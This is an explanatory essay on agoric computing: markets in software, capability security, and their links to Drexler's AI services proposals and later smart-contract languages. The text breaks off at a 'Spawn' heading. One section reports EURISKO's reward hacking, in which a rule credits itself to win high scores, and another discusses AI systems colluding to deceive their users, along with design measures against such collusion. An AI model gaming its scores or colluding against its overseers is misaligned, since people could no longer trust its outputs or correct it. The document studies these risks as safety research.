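# Agoric computing's influence on comprehensive AI services and on plans for a decentralized civilization of humans and AIs

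## The 1988 proposal to run software as a market

Agoric computing is an approach to software design in which the parts of a system own resources such as memory and processor time, charge one another for services, and coordinate through prices instead of a central program. The name comes from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting place and market. Mark S. Miller, then at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, and K. Eric Drexler, then at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proposed it in three papers published in 1988 in the book *The Ecology of Computation*. Two later proposals about AI are connected to this work or resemble it. In 2019 Drexler described advanced AI as comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each deliver bounded results. The Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit, has proposed a plan for voluntary cooperation among humans and AIs that relies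 on a form of software security the 1988 papers also used.

Agoric computing began with the more modest problem of dividing the resources of a computer or network among competing programs. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler defined an agoric system as a software system that uses market mechanisms, built on foundations that let its parts hold and exchange information, access and resources. In their sketch, storage and processors have owners, who charge the programs that use them. Each program passes its costs on to the program it serves, possibly adding a royalty, until a human user pays the bill. If that user also owns the machine and all the software, the payments return to the user with no net gain, but the system now has a running record of what each activity costs.

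### The argument about knowledge

The central argument for the proposal comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that economic planning would be purely a problem of logic if somebody had all the facts, but that nobody ever does. The facts that matter are things like an idle machine, a surplus of stock or a ship sailing half empty. These facts change from day to day, and people on the spot know them. Statistics sent to a central board leave out the differences of place and quality that a decision may depend on.

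Hayek used tin to illustrate how prices get around this. If a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a source of supply disappears, the price rises and users elsewhere use less, without needing to know which of the two happened. The change then affects the makers of substitutes, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone knows the cause.

Carried over to computers and laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

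1. In a large system with varied hardware and many authors, knowledge about trade-offs (which task is urgent, which could make do with less memory) lies scattered among thousands of programmers and the programs they write.
2. An operating system that allocates resources by fixed, general rules cannot gather that knowledge, and would choke on it if it could.
3. A market price condenses the relevant part of it into a number. A program that sells its output for more than its inputs cost is adding value as the rest of the system measures value, and its author needs to know nothing more about the rest of the system.
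4. Simple programs can act sensibly on prices.
5. Above some size of transaction, better allocation is worth more than the trouble of bidding, bargaining and keeping accounts.
6. Large open systems, in which software from owners with different goals runs across many machines, should therefore allocate resources through prices.

Hayek supplies the points about knowledge and prices. The claims that simple programs can trade and that trading pays for itself need support of their own, and Miller and Drexler treated both as real questions. The point about prices also carries a condition. Prices track costs when many sellers compete, and a program with no rival can charge what it likes. (Miller and Drexler also suggested that a market of this kind could itself count as intelligent, but the case for prices does not need that.)

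Miller and Drexler thought programmers had already moved halfway toward a market without noticing. The first programs were small enough for one person to manage. As programs grew, one routine would alter data that another relied on, causing bugs. Object-oriented programming dealt with this through encapsulation, which gives each unit of code a private space that other code cannot touch. Miller and Drexler called this a reinvention of property rights, and they adapted a sentence of Hayek's about what law does for individuals by substituting encapsulation for law. Each unit now controlled its own data, but a systems programmer still set the rules for how all of them shared memory and processor time.

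### Objects, capabilities and money

In the 1988 papers, an object is a unit of software, from a few lines of code to an entire running database, that keeps its own internal state and acts by exchanging messages. Encapsulation is the rule that one object cannot read or alter another's contents. Programmers ordinarily value it because it keeps designs tidy, but in a market it must also provide security against people who try to get around it. If rivals could read an object's contents, they would copy valuable code, and writing such code would stop being profitable. If they could tamper with the contents, no object could rely on another's future behavior, or even on its own.

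Agoric systems extend the rule from information to access. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object that both names it and gives the right to use it. Under capability security, object A can get access to object B in only three ways:

- A's creator already had access to B and built A with it.
- An object that had access to B sent that access to A in a message.
- A created B.

A diagram in *Markets and Computation* shows how one object can give another access to a third. Foo can reach both Bar and Baz. Foo sends Bar a message containing a copy of its access to Baz, and from then on Bar can use Baz too. Languages that let code reach arbitrary memory addresses, or that share global variables, break the scheme because they let code gain access that nobody granted. Where the scheme holds, a small object does not have to check the credentials behind every message, since its creator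 can decide who is able to send it messages.

Miller and Drexler also warned that security cannot be added on top of an insecure programming language. Almost any language can imitate any other, so a secure language can be written in an insecure one, and programs in the secure language will be safe from one another. But security depends on limiting what code can do, and a new layer does not limit the code beneath it. That code can still bypass the protections and wreck the system.

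Encapsulating resources was the newer step. A round-robin scheduler gives every running process an equal turn on the processor, so four processes each get a quarter of the time. If one of them spawns four more, the other three drop to an eighth each, while the one that spawned them and its new processes together get five eighths. The processor is a commons, so it tends to be overused. In an agoric system, a memory block or a slice of processor time belongs to an object until the object sells it, so the cost of waste falls on the wasteful object and its customers. In Miller and Drexler's comparison, the existing designs they favored, such as the Actor languages and the Mach operating system, protected information and access but not resources. An operating system proposed by Yeshayahu Artsy and Miron Livny covered all three but did not yet extend to distributed systems.

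One of the companion papers, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller 1988), proposed initial mechanisms for allocating processor time and storage. In the auction for processor time, a waiting bid rises automatically until it wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Objects pay rent for storage and charge the objects that use or retain them to cover it. A landlord evicts any object that cannot pay.

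A software market needs a currency, and the foundations can provide an official one inside a single machine. For payments between machines whose owners distrust each other, Miller and Drexler knew of no secure method that didn't require a third machine, trusted by both sides, to act as a bank and confirm transfers. They expected a variety of local currencies with exchange rates among them.

Payments between owners would also let developers charge for each use of their software instead of each copy. Suppose a simple program uses five sophisticated ones as components. If each component is sold by the copy, the simple program has to cost at least the sum of the five licenses, even for a buyer who will run it twice a year. Charging per use would let that buyer pay only for those two runs, and it would give programmers a reason to write small reusable components. This only works if the customer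 cannot copy the code, so Miller and Drexler suggested either keeping it on secure remote machines or shipping it encrypted to "opaque boxes", sealed computers that wipe their own keys when sensors detect tampering.

A tiny object can hardly be expected to negotiate in such a market, so the 1988 proposal included business agents, separate objects that make market decisions for their clients much as a real-estate agent does for someone looking for a house. Many small objects can share an agent and split its cost. They can also start with an agent already assigned, so they don't need one agent to choose another.

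Agents need some way to judge whom to deal with. In a negative reputation system, they avoid anyone with a bad record, but this fails wherever new names are easy to get, because a cheat can return under a new one. In a positive system, they seek out those they have reason to expect good service from. This requires only that nobody can pass as somebody else, so Miller and Drexler expected software markets to use it. A newcomer with no record could post a cash bond, though that requires a third party to hold the money and judge the work. Reputation services could operate like restaurant critics, buying anonymously and selling what they learn, which gives providers a reason to treat all customers well.

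### Price as an interface for cost

Miller and Drexler distinguished a program's competence, which is what it can do given enough resources, from its performance, which is how much time and memory it takes. Programmers could keep competence manageable in large systems by using message protocols, which define the requests an object accepts and the replies it gives. Someone who knows an object's protocol can use the object without knowing how it works inside. Programmers had no similar boundary for performance, so they had to examine an object's internals to find out how much time and memory a request would take.

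In the 1988 proposal, an object charges a fee for each request. The fee covers the memory and processor time the object uses, plus whatever its own suppliers charge, so the caller learns the total cost without having to know how the object or its suppliers work.

Their running example is a lookup table, which stores values and returns the one that belongs to a given key. A linked list takes new entries quickly but is slow to search. In a balanced tree, the time for both operations grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. A table with a copy at every site is quick to read but slow to change, because every copy must be locked and updated. All of these can support the same protocol, so they are functionally interchangeable. Ordinarily, a programmer picks one and the choice stays fixed in the code. A lookup-table agent could monitor how a client uses the table, supply whichever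 kind is cheapest for that pattern, and switch when the pattern or the price of memory changes. A program could even use a kind of table invented after the program was written.

The same logic gives a rule for caching, which means storing a result instead of recomputing it each time. If storage costs *s* per hour, the expected number of requests per hour is *r*, and each recomputation costs *c*, then storing the result is worthwhile whenever *s* < *r* × *c*, ignoring the overhead of caching itself. In an invented example with ten requests an hour and a recomputing cost of 2 units, storage is worth buying at any price below 20 units an hour. When memory becomes scarce, its price rises and programs drop the least useful caches. When processor time becomes more expensive, they cache more. These adjustments follow from prices, so no central program has to detect shortages and direct the response.

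Kinds of memory differ in delay, reliability and security as well as price, so the terms of the deal have to specify these properties separately from the price.

### Two tasks and two machines

Miller and Drexler compared their approach with Enterprise, a system by Thomas Malone and colleagues for sharing out tasks in a network of workstations, to show what prices add to a scheduler. Enterprise worked a little like a market. A machine with a task to place broadcast a request, other machines answered with estimated completion times, and the task normally went to the machine with the earliest estimate. But the system involved no payments, and fixed priorities settled conflicts between tasks.

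A high-priority theorem prover and a lower-priority simulation of fluid flow might compete for two computers of the period, a Vax 780 with an array processor and a slower Vax 750 without one. Both tasks would run better on the 780, but the theorem prover would gain only a little, while the simulation would gain enormously from the array processor. Enterprise would give the 780 to the theorem prover because it has higher priority.

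The 1988 paper gives no numbers for this, so the values below are invented. Each value is the most that a task's owner would pay for a given machine.

| Task | Vax 780 with array processor | Vax 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover (high priority) | 100 | 90 |
| Fluid-flow simulation (lower priority) | 80 | 10 |

Both machines start at a price of zero. At first both tasks bid for the 780, so its price rises while the 750 stays free. Once the price passes 10, the theorem prover does better on the 750, where it gets a value of 90 for free, so it stops bidding and the simulation takes the 780 for about 10 units. The total value of the work done is 90 + 80 = 170, compared with 100 + 10 = 110 under fixed priorities.

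The priority ranking correctly put the theorem prover first, since it values each machine more than the simulation does. But a ranking doesn't record how much each task loses by taking its second choice, which here is 10 for the theorem prover and 70 for the simulation. In a market, if the theorem prover already has the machine they both prefer, the simulation can pay it to move. Ignoring the cost of the move, any payment between 10 and 70 makes both better off.

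A central scheduler that had all four numbers could find the better assignment with two additions. But it has no way to get accurate numbers, because owners who pay nothing for reporting a high figure have an incentive to exaggerate. Bidding real money makes exaggeration costly, and Drexler and Miller chose a second-price rule for their processor auction because it rewards bidders for working out what the slice is actually worth.

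Bids also depend on budgets. A task can outbid another only if someone has given it enough money, so whoever sets the budgets must still judge which tasks are important. I. E. Sutherland's 1968 auction of computer time, which Miller and Drexler discuss, made this explicit by giving users tokens according to their priority.

### Where trade should stop

Much of the economy does without prices, which is odd if they coordinate so well. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that a worker usually moves from one department to another because a manager said to, not because relative prices changed. Coase's explanation was that using the market has costs beyond the price of the thing traded, because someone has to find out what the prices are, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. A firm saves on these transaction costs by replacing many contracts with one, under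 which the worker agrees to follow directions within limits. It grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

Miller and Drexler applied this to software. For very small objects, the overhead of even simple accounting would cancel any gain from flexible decisions. For medium-sized objects, accounting is useful for planning, but negotiation still has too much overhead. Only large objects making large transactions should negotiate fully. Small objects would therefore form "firms" with simple internal rules for dividing income, and the whole system would consist of "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". The phrase resembles one Coase had quoted from the economist D. H. Robertson, who described "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of unconscious cooperation.

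Malone had suggested that transaction costs might nearly disappear in software, since a programmer can write traders that do not cheat. Miller and Drexler accepted this for programs from a single author or team. But programs in an open system have many authors, who have reasons to take advantage of each other.

Miller and Drexler argued that markets work better than fixed rules only above a certain size of system, and they left competition to determine that size. This is sensible economics, but it makes the claim hard to test, because anyone who finds a system running well on fixed rules can say that it is still too small. Miller and Drexler gave scale as one reason why nobody had yet built an agoric system.

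### Whether simple programs can trade

Human markets rely on human intelligence, but the objects in an early agoric system would have very little intelligence. Miller and Drexler conceded that their case therefore "cannot rest on analogy alone", so they looked for evidence about how little a trader needs to know.

Miller and Drexler drew on laboratory economics. In a double auction, buyers raise their bids and sellers lower their asking prices until the two meet. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reported a series of experimental games that tested the theory of competitive markets. According to Econlib's *Experimental Economics*, Vernon Smith concluded from this work that a defined set of trading rules produces an efficient price. Miller and Drexler relied on a 1986 article in which Smith reviewed such experiments. In some of them, participants traded abstract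 tokens and could communicate only by bidding and accepting. They did no sophisticated calculation and knew neither economic theory nor one another's preferences, yet prices converged quickly on the theoretically optimal level.

The participants were still people, though the rules let them use little of their ability. Spencer Star's work, also from 1986, was more directly relevant to the argument. Star ran double auctions among software traders with simple decision procedures and got comparable efficiency. John Miller (a different Miller), Richard Palmer and John Rust later had a mixed collection of computer programs trade in a simplified double auction. Prices typically converged to the competitive equilibrium, and allocations were nearly 100% efficient. A simple rule of thumb also beat programs that used statistical forecasts, explicit optimization or learning algorithms.

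This evidence is decent support for the claim that trading does not take much intelligence, but weaker support for markets in computing resources. A token in a laboratory has a clear value to its holder. A program in a working agoric system would have to buy processor time and memory together, since either is useless without the other. It would also have to estimate the value of results when that value depends on a customer several steps away.

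Drexler and Miller's other evidence was an interpolation: market mechanisms could handle processor scheduling and the clearing of unused memory at the bottom of the scale, and they work in human society at the top, so one might expect them to work in between. But the evidence at the bottom consisted of algorithms on paper, which they offered as a proof of concept "or at least evidence-of-concept". Also, objects in the middle of the scale are complex enough to deceive one another but not intelligent enough to detect the deception.

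### How a software market would differ from a human one

Miller and Drexler called the concrete parallels between computers and economies rough. Memory is a bit like land, or perhaps like a raw material, and processor time is something like labor or fuel. They thought the differences mattered as much as the likenesses, because an arrangement that fails among people might work among programs. They listed some in *Markets and Computation*, and Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, gave a longer list:

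- Computation need not affect any object that has not consented. Processor time, memory and communication capacity can all have owners, so there is no shared air for anyone to pollute.
- Rules can be real constraints. Human law catches some thieves and punishes them afterwards, whereas encapsulation leaves an object with no operation by which it could steal.
- Because encapsulation rules out force, nobody needs a police force, and the question of who watches the police does not arise.
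- The main product is information, which does not run out as a stock of goods does.
- A specialized workforce consists of copies. It can grow almost instantly and shrink without anguish, and a program that goes broke does not suffer.
- A successful program can own its earnings and make varied copies of itself. Among humans, the profit from a good business idea goes to whoever happens to hold the idea.

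Most of the later interest is in the points about consent and rules, both of which have limits. An externality is a gain or loss that a transaction causes for someone who did not agree to it, and that the price does not reflect. Miller and Drexler claimed that software could largely avoid externalities in the basic resources of computation. They also expected agoric systems to sell services to people, hire people and buy hardware. Encapsulation between objects does not determine how those dealings affect third parties outside the machine.

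The rules bind only code that runs above the layer enforcing them. This follows from Miller and Drexler's warning about secure languages on insecure foundations, and it is why they wanted opaque boxes. Someone who controls the lower layer can break the rules as a person can break a law, and only penalties remain to deter them.

*Comparative Ecology* lists four problems that would remain even in a perfectly secure system: fraud, economy-wide fluctuations, monopolies and public goods. A simple local rule can stop theft, but to stop all fraud, a system would have to interpret every promise any object can express in any protocol and recognize whether the object had kept it. Miller and Drexler considered only one anti-fraud law both essential and feasible, a ban on using another's trademark. Acting against monopolies would first require defining an industry and unfair practice within it. Public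 goods benefit people who do not pay for them. Clever design could turn many of them into goods that can be sold, but Miller and Drexler judged the problem intractable in a market framework for the rest. They thought the game theory of fluctuations and monopolies so complex that arguing about it in advance might be fruitless, and proposed building markets with no protection against either and observing the results.

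## Early arguments about AI made of many parts, 1986 to 1990

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), published two years before the agoric papers, argued for nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things by handling individual atoms and molecules. Its opening chapter describes the computers of the day as "still stupid". Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT who chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, wrote in the foreword that engineers who could assemble parts as small as atoms and molecules could build intelligent machines from them, perhaps with trillions of tiny processors working in parallel. Minsky could compare AI's possible effect on how people think only to the effects of language and writing.

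Minsky did not explain how trillions of processors would divide up their work. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler expected nanotechnology to put more computing power on a desk than a billion 1980s mainframes had. They gave this as one reason central planning of computer resources would stop working.

### The marketplace of mind

"The marketplace of mind", a section of the same paper, argues that a software market could help people build AI and that the market itself would in some sense be intelligent.

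Many AI programs of the 1980s depended on facts and rules that people had to write down, and researchers called the difficulty of gathering these the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Miller and Drexler's first argument was that payment per use would ease this bottleneck by rewarding people who put what they know into programs and sell the answers. The knowledge would stay private for a while, but eventually competitors would learn it too, and the price of the answers would fall toward the cost of computing them.

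The second argument starts from human society, which Miller and Drexler suggested was the most intelligent system then known. They argued that no individual could match the computer industry's achievements or the speed at which it solved problems, and that industry is only a small part of society. To those who call society stupid because its structure is far from optimal, they replied that the brain's structure presumably is too. They acknowledged that committees and crowds can be foolish, but argued that judging society's intelligence by them is like judging a person's intelligence by the intestines.

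Miller and Drexler needed a measure of intelligence that applies to both a person and a society. Someone taking an intelligence test pursues goals set by the tester, in the time the tester allows. A society can likewise be judged by how well it achieves goals that individuals set, using resources that individuals provide. By this measure, a system's intelligence depends on how wide a range of goals it can achieve, and how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. *Comparative Ecology* illustrates this with a sealed box that has a window for passing in problems and rewards. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy but barely responds to the rewards. A box with a person inside solves many more problems, and one containing an industrial civilization solves far more still.

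A system can score well on this measure without being an individual, being conscious or having a will. The measure is reasonable, but the comparison with society mostly shows range and speed. A fair test of the computer industry's efficiency would have to count the working time of the great many people in it. Those people are also already intelligent, so the example is good evidence that markets can combine intelligence, but much weaker evidence that a market could produce it from simple programs.

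### Whether such a system has goals

Miller and Drexler added that the parts of an agoric system will have diverse goals, while the system as a whole "will typically have no goals". This matters a good deal if the system is powerful, because a system without goals has no reason to resist its users. *Markets and Computation* supports the claim only with a citation and the comparison with human society.

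An AI system made of diverse parts could still pursue a single plan. A company can follow one plan for years even though its employees want different things. Miller and Drexler expected software "firms" of this kind, with central direction inside them.

*Comparative Ecology* provides a better argument in its account of trade, in which each trade moves the system toward Pareto optimality, a state where no further deal would benefit both sides. Many states meet this condition, and they differ in who ends up with what. A system with a goal would prefer some of these states to others, but trade alone does not lead to any particular one. Where it stops depends on who owned what at the start and which deals came first.

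However, two other points in the same paper suggest that a market can behave as if it had a goal. The first is that if an outside funder controls the supply of new money, the programs that survive are those that meet the funder's criteria, so the whole system becomes better at whatever the funder pays for. The system would look most like it had a single goal if one customer dominated the market, since thousands of customers would want different things.

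Miller and Drexler also observed that profitable businesses, vote-winning politicians and growing agencies come to dominate their fields almost by definition. An institution can therefore pursue profit, votes or growth even if everyone in it is selfless. A market of programs would likewise select for programs that earn money, whatever its designers intended.

The claim is therefore true by definition, since a system can have range, speed and efficiency without having a goal. Whether a particular market of programs acts as if it had a goal depends on who funds it, how concentrated its ownership is, and what kinds of programs survive in it.

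### Why trade would replace predation

Miller and Drexler wanted to predict which kinds of program would survive. They treated any set of evolving entities that interact under fixed rules as an ecosystem. They then looked for its evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rivals cannot displace once it is common.

Their simplest example was a tournament that Robert Axelrod had run among computer programs. In each move, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A "sucker" always cooperates, and the simplest "con man" always defects. TIT FOR TAT, the program that won, cooperates on the first move and then copies whatever the other player did last. Over a game of 200 moves, the payoffs add up as follows:

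| Player's score | Against a sucker | Against TIT FOR TAT | Against a con man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucker | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| TIT FOR TAT | 600 | 600 | 199 |
| Con man | 1,000 | 204 | 200 |

Con men do very well while there are suckers to exploit, but once the suckers are gone, they mostly meet one another and score 200. If a share *p* of a large population plays TIT FOR TAT and the rest are con men, a TIT FOR TAT player averages 600*p* + 199(1 − *p*) and a con man averages 204*p* + 200(1 − *p*). TIT FOR TAT scores higher whenever *p* exceeds 1/397, or about a quarter of one percent. This agrees with Miller and Drexler, who held that a few scattered TIT FOR TAT players cannot invade a population of con men, but a slightly larger group can take it over.

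Different rules favor different strategies. In nature, physical law is the only rule, so an animal can take what it needs by force. Predators develop better "teeth" and prey better "armor" (which here includes a gazelle's legs and a skunk's scent), and both sides use up resources in the arms race. Trees similarly waste resources by growing enormous trunks to get above their neighbors, when plants that cooperated could catch the same light at ground level.

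An idealized market adds rules against taking another's property and against using another's trademark. A program that needs something must then offer the owner something in return. Giving things away is a losing strategy, so programs that live on gifts soon fail as well. Unforgeable trademarks let honest sellers build reputations, and customers who check what they buy drive out dishonest sellers. Miller and Drexler called the resulting stable strategy "productive and wary". Sellers in the same industry still compete, but by trying to be more useful to everyone else.

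Miller and Drexler also believed that existing human markets are mainly cooperative, though they admitted that they could not prove it. Their evidence was that ecology textbooks map who eats whom, while economics textbooks map who trades with whom. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because textbooks reflect what each field has found useful to study.

The argument from rules is much stronger, but it assumes that the rules already hold. People moved from predation to trade by creating laws, courts and banks. As Miller and Drexler pointed out, the laws of biology did not bring about this change. Markets did not either, since a market needs protection from force before it can work. If a program can get around encapsulation, it can again take instead of trade, and the analysis of teeth and armor applies.

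Miller and Drexler called a market "direct" if successful programs keep their own earnings and copy themselves. Human markets are indirect and spread good practices slowly, because firms copy one another's methods badly. In a direct market, programs can also hold shares in the earnings of successful programs they created. Miller and Drexler expected this to encourage even the invention of new forms of business, which human markets reward poorly.

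They acknowledged that a direct market is closer to "social darwinism" than the evolution of human societies is, but this did not trouble them because programs do not suffer when they go bankrupt. However, a direct market would also favor programs that are good at acquiring resources and copying themselves. Encapsulation would limit how programs could do this, but customers would also have to notice when they were paying for something harmful.

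### Parasites in EURISKO

Miller and Drexler used Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO as an example of an artificial ecosystem going wrong. EURISKO consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring subjects such as war games and chip design. Some of these rules created other rules and scored them for "interestingness", and rules with higher scores got more processing time. The scoring rules could themselves evolve, unlike those in Lenat's earlier program, AM, so EURISKO could improve its own standards for scoring.

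During one run, a scoring rule reached the maximum score by listing itself as a creator of whatever rules were doing well. AI researchers now call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. Lenat limited the problem by adjusting sets of rules by hand and placing some on a protected level that could not evolve. Miller and Drexler objected that protection would solve the problem only if every rule that assigned scores were frozen, which would stop a large part of the system from adapting.

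Banning rules from rating themselves highly would not be enough, because they could collude. A rule that regularly gets high ratings from one judge benefits from sending some of its resources back to that judge, since this gives the judge more influence.

Miller and Drexler traced the trouble to the design, in which processing time was a commons, as it is under a round-robin scheduler, and any scoring rule could create claims on that time out of nothing. They proposed making rules pay for processing time, and for one another's services, in a currency that none of them could create. In an invented example, two useless rules start with 100 units of currency between them and spend 2 units on processing time in each round of praising each other. Payments between them don't change their total, so they will run out after 50 rounds unless someone else gives them money.

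This remedy is attractive because nobody has to recognize a parasite, just as conservation of energy rules out perpetual-motion machines without anyone inspecting the designs. But the remedy works only against groups of rules that pay themselves. A group can still get rich by producing bad work that looks good to an outside funder. Miller and Drexler wanted funders to reward end results and let investors inside the system judge the intermediate steps, which is sensible when funders can tell good results from bad ones. They offered the market-based version of EURISKO as a design to try, and described many of the paper's points as hypotheses that needed testing.

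### Trustworthy answers from untrusted systems

The 1988 papers briefly discuss lying. An appendix to *Markets and Computation* recommends skepticism, which lets an object keep reasoning sensibly when others occasionally lie to it. Skepticism depends on encapsulation, because without it a liar could bypass the object's skepticism by "the equivalent of brain surgery". This advice is reasonable for dealing with programs of similar ability, but less helpful to a person questioning an AI system much more intelligent than any human.

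Drexler discussed that problem with Minsky a couple of years later. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk given in London, Drexler (2018) recalled conversations about AI safety around 1990, after which Minsky said to write the ideas up. In the acknowledgements of a technical report of the same title, Drexler (2019) dated the conversation to "circa 1990" and described its subject as a game-theoretic approach to getting trustworthy answers from superintelligent AI systems that are not themselves trusted. Drexler put off the writing for more than 25 years. Both accounts are Drexler's recollections, and neither connects the idea with agoric computing.

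The 2019 report contains a refined version of the approach, so some of its details may be much later than 1990. (The acknowledgements give the wrong number for the section, which is 20 rather than 16.) The basic idea is to have several AI systems check one another's answers. The familiar objection is that they might collude to deceive the people asking. Drexler replied that collusion is fragile, and that designers can make it harder:

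- They can use many systems, so that a conspiracy needs many members.
- They can give the systems different histories, information and objectives, with some proposing answers and others looking for faults. Any one critic could then expose the deception.
- They can give each problem to fixed copies that have no memory of earlier problems, so that the systems cannot build up a relationship.
- They can withhold information about the wider situation, so that no system knows what the others know.

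A skeptic might say that superintelligent systems would work out that others like them exist, and would cooperate without needing to communicate. Drexler answered that they would also work out that unlike systems exist, including judges and competitors, and would see that a conspiracy was likely to fail. That answer depends on how much the systems differ. Drexler himself lists similar histories and objectives among the conditions that help collusion, and systems trained in much the same way may share both. The people in charge must also be able to tell a sound criticism from a false one.

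Participants in the 1988 market have a reason to trade honestly because they meet again, remember what happened and can recognize one another. Drexler's later design nearly reverses these conditions, removing memory and repeated dealings so that AI systems cannot learn to cooperate against their users. A designer who wants AI systems both to trade and to check one another would have to decide where each set of conditions applies.

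### Which claims concern safety

Most of the arguments from these years are about coordination: how to bring scattered knowledge together, how a market can solve problems that no individual could, and why trade yields more than predation once theft is impossible. Miller and Drexler separated intelligence from will to explain how a market could be intelligent. They did not conclude from this that advanced AI would be safe.

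Encapsulation and the conserved currency address safety in a limited sense, by protecting programs and their owners from theft and parasites. Of these ideas, only the approach that Drexler discussed with Minsky was designed for AI systems that are more capable than their users and may be trying to deceive them.

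## What was built between 1990 and 2018: secure objects and few internal markets

The 1988 papers proposed software objects that strangers could safely connect to one another, with prices to coordinate the objects. Over the next three decades, programmers built secure objects in several languages, but markets inside software mostly remained research prototypes. Amazon ran the one large public market for computing, an auction of spare machines, and dropped the bidding after almost eight years.

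### Capability languages from E to secure JavaScript

Miller spent much of this period on the security half of agoric computing. Miller and others described the programming language Joule in a 1995 report for the company Agorics. A later language, E, was for programs spread across machines whose owners distrust one another.

*Capability-Based Financial Instruments* (Miller, Morningstar and Frantz, 2000) applied E to smart contracts, programs that enforce the terms of a deal through their own behavior. Each new kind of contract between mutually suspicious parties effectively needed its own cryptographic protocol, and such protocols are too hard and expensive to design one by one. Capabilities, the unforgeable references of the 1988 papers, were meant to spare programmers this work, much as logic gates let circuit designers build large circuits without working out the analog details. A programmer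 writes the contract in terms of objects, and E supplies the cryptography. The paper demonstrated this with a covered call (an option to buy an asset that the seller already holds) among five mutually suspicious parties.

Miller's doctoral thesis at Johns Hopkins University, *Robust Composition* (2006), treated access control together with concurrency control, which governs what happens when several requests arrive at once. One of its ideas is defensive consistency, which means that an object keeps its own data valid and serves its well-behaved clients correctly, whatever its other clients do.

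*Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript* (2013), by Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh, brought these ideas to a language that many non-experts already used. Their Secure EcmaScript (SES) is a restricted form of JavaScript that makes the standard global objects read-only and gives foreign code only the powers that somebody explicitly hands it. This is compatible with the 1988 warning about building on insecure foundations, because SES restricts the untrusted code and still relies on the machine underneath. Between machines, a capability becomes a web address containing a long random string. Nobody can guess the string, so people can get it only from someone who has it.

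The 2013 paper still used the economic reasoning of the 1988 agoric papers. It compared access control lists, in which an administrator records who may do what, to a commons managed by rules, and capabilities to private property, which owners can pass on without asking anyone. Lists work in many settings but are hard to keep up to date as users and uses multiply. This is close to Hayek's argument about central planning, applied to permissions instead of processor time.

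### Swapping money for shares through an escrow object

If Alice gives Bob a capability, both of them have it. Money has to be exclusive, so Miller and colleagues built it as a layer on top of capabilities. The issuer of a currency keeps each balance in an object called a purse. Anyone with a capability to a purse can empty it by requesting a deposit from it into another purse of the same currency. The issuer's code checks that the source is a genuine purse with enough money, then changes both balances in one uninterrupted step.

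In their main example, Alice wants to swap $10 for 7 of Bob's shares, and neither is willing to go first. Both trust the money issuer, the share issuer and an escrow agent, though these three need not know or trust one another. The swap works like this:

1. Alice creates a new money purse containing $10 and an empty purse for shares. Bob creates a purse containing 7 shares and an empty purse for money.
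2. Each sends the agent capabilities to both new purses, the amount they expect to receive, and a channel for cancelling.
3. The agent needs escrow purses of its own. If it simply asked Alice's money purse to make one, Alice could have supplied a fake that acknowledges deposits without moving any money. If it asked Bob's, a fake could return a purse that Bob controls. All genuine purses of one currency share the same purse-making function, so the agent checks that Alice's money purse and Bob's have it in common, and uses that. It does the same for the shares.
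4. The agent moves the $10 and the 7 shares into the escrow purses.
5. If both deposits succeed before anyone cancels, the agent decides to go ahead. If a deposit fails or someone cancels first, it calls off the swap. It makes this decision only once.
6. The agent pays the money to Bob and the shares to Alice, or returns both to where they came from.

| Stage | Alice's capabilities | Bob's capabilities | The agent's capabilities |
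|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | Alice's main purses | Bob's main purses | No purses |
| After step 1 | Main purses, the $10 purse, an empty share purse | Main purses, the 7-share purse, an empty money purse | No purses |
| After step 2 | The same | The same | The four new purses |
| After step 3 | The same | The same | The four new purses and two empty escrow purses |
| After steps 4 and 5 | The same, but the $10 purse is now empty | The same, but the 7-share purse is now empty | The same, with $10 and 7 shares in escrow |
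| After a successful step 6 | The same, with 7 shares in the new share purse | The same, with $10 in the new money purse | The same, with both escrow purses empty |

Alice and Bob can never use each other's purses, because neither receives a capability to the other's. Alice can spend the $10 elsewhere before step 4, but then the deposit fails and Bob keeps the shares. After step 4, Alice has no capability to the purse that holds the money.

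The code turns every message on the cancellation channel into a failure. If the agent instead accepted any message there as the outcome, Alice could send "success" and receive the shares without paying.

The agent must be honest, because it could steal what is in escrow. It also still holds a capability to the purse that receives Alice's shares, so she has a reason to move them to a main purse soon after they arrive.

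For a custom deal, Alice and Bob may not find a trusted specialist, but they can use a general-purpose host that runs any contract they agree on. Bob sends the host the contract's code and gets a single-use token for each side. Alice sends the host her token with the code and role that Bob described. The host lets her join only if both match the token, so she doesn't have to trust Bob's description of the contract.

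The escrow contract is 42 lines of JavaScript. Drossopoulou, Noble and Miller specified it in *Swapsies on the Internet* and argued informally that the code meets the specification. They and Murray later gave a formal proof in *Reasoning about Risk and Trust in an Open World*. This is much stronger support than the 1988 papers had for any of their market mechanisms.

The 2013 analysis covers cheating only by Alice or Bob. It also assumes that purses survive crashes, which depended on software that Miller and colleagues had not finished. The contract handles only rights that an issuer can record. It guarantees that 7 shares arrive, but not that they are worth $10. If Bob were selling a medical diagnosis, the same code could deliver the file without checking whether the diagnosis was right.

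By the late 2010s Miller was chief scientist of another company, Agoric, which builds a platform for smart contracts and describes the 1988 papers as foundational. This work descends directly from the original proposal but leaves out most of its ideas about computing resources. In the escrow example, nobody pays for the agent's processor time. Nick Szabo pointed out in *Scarce Objects* that basic capabilities control whether someone can use a resource, but not how much of it they use. He proposed limiting the resources used per call and per ticket, and the number of tickets issued.

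### Spawn

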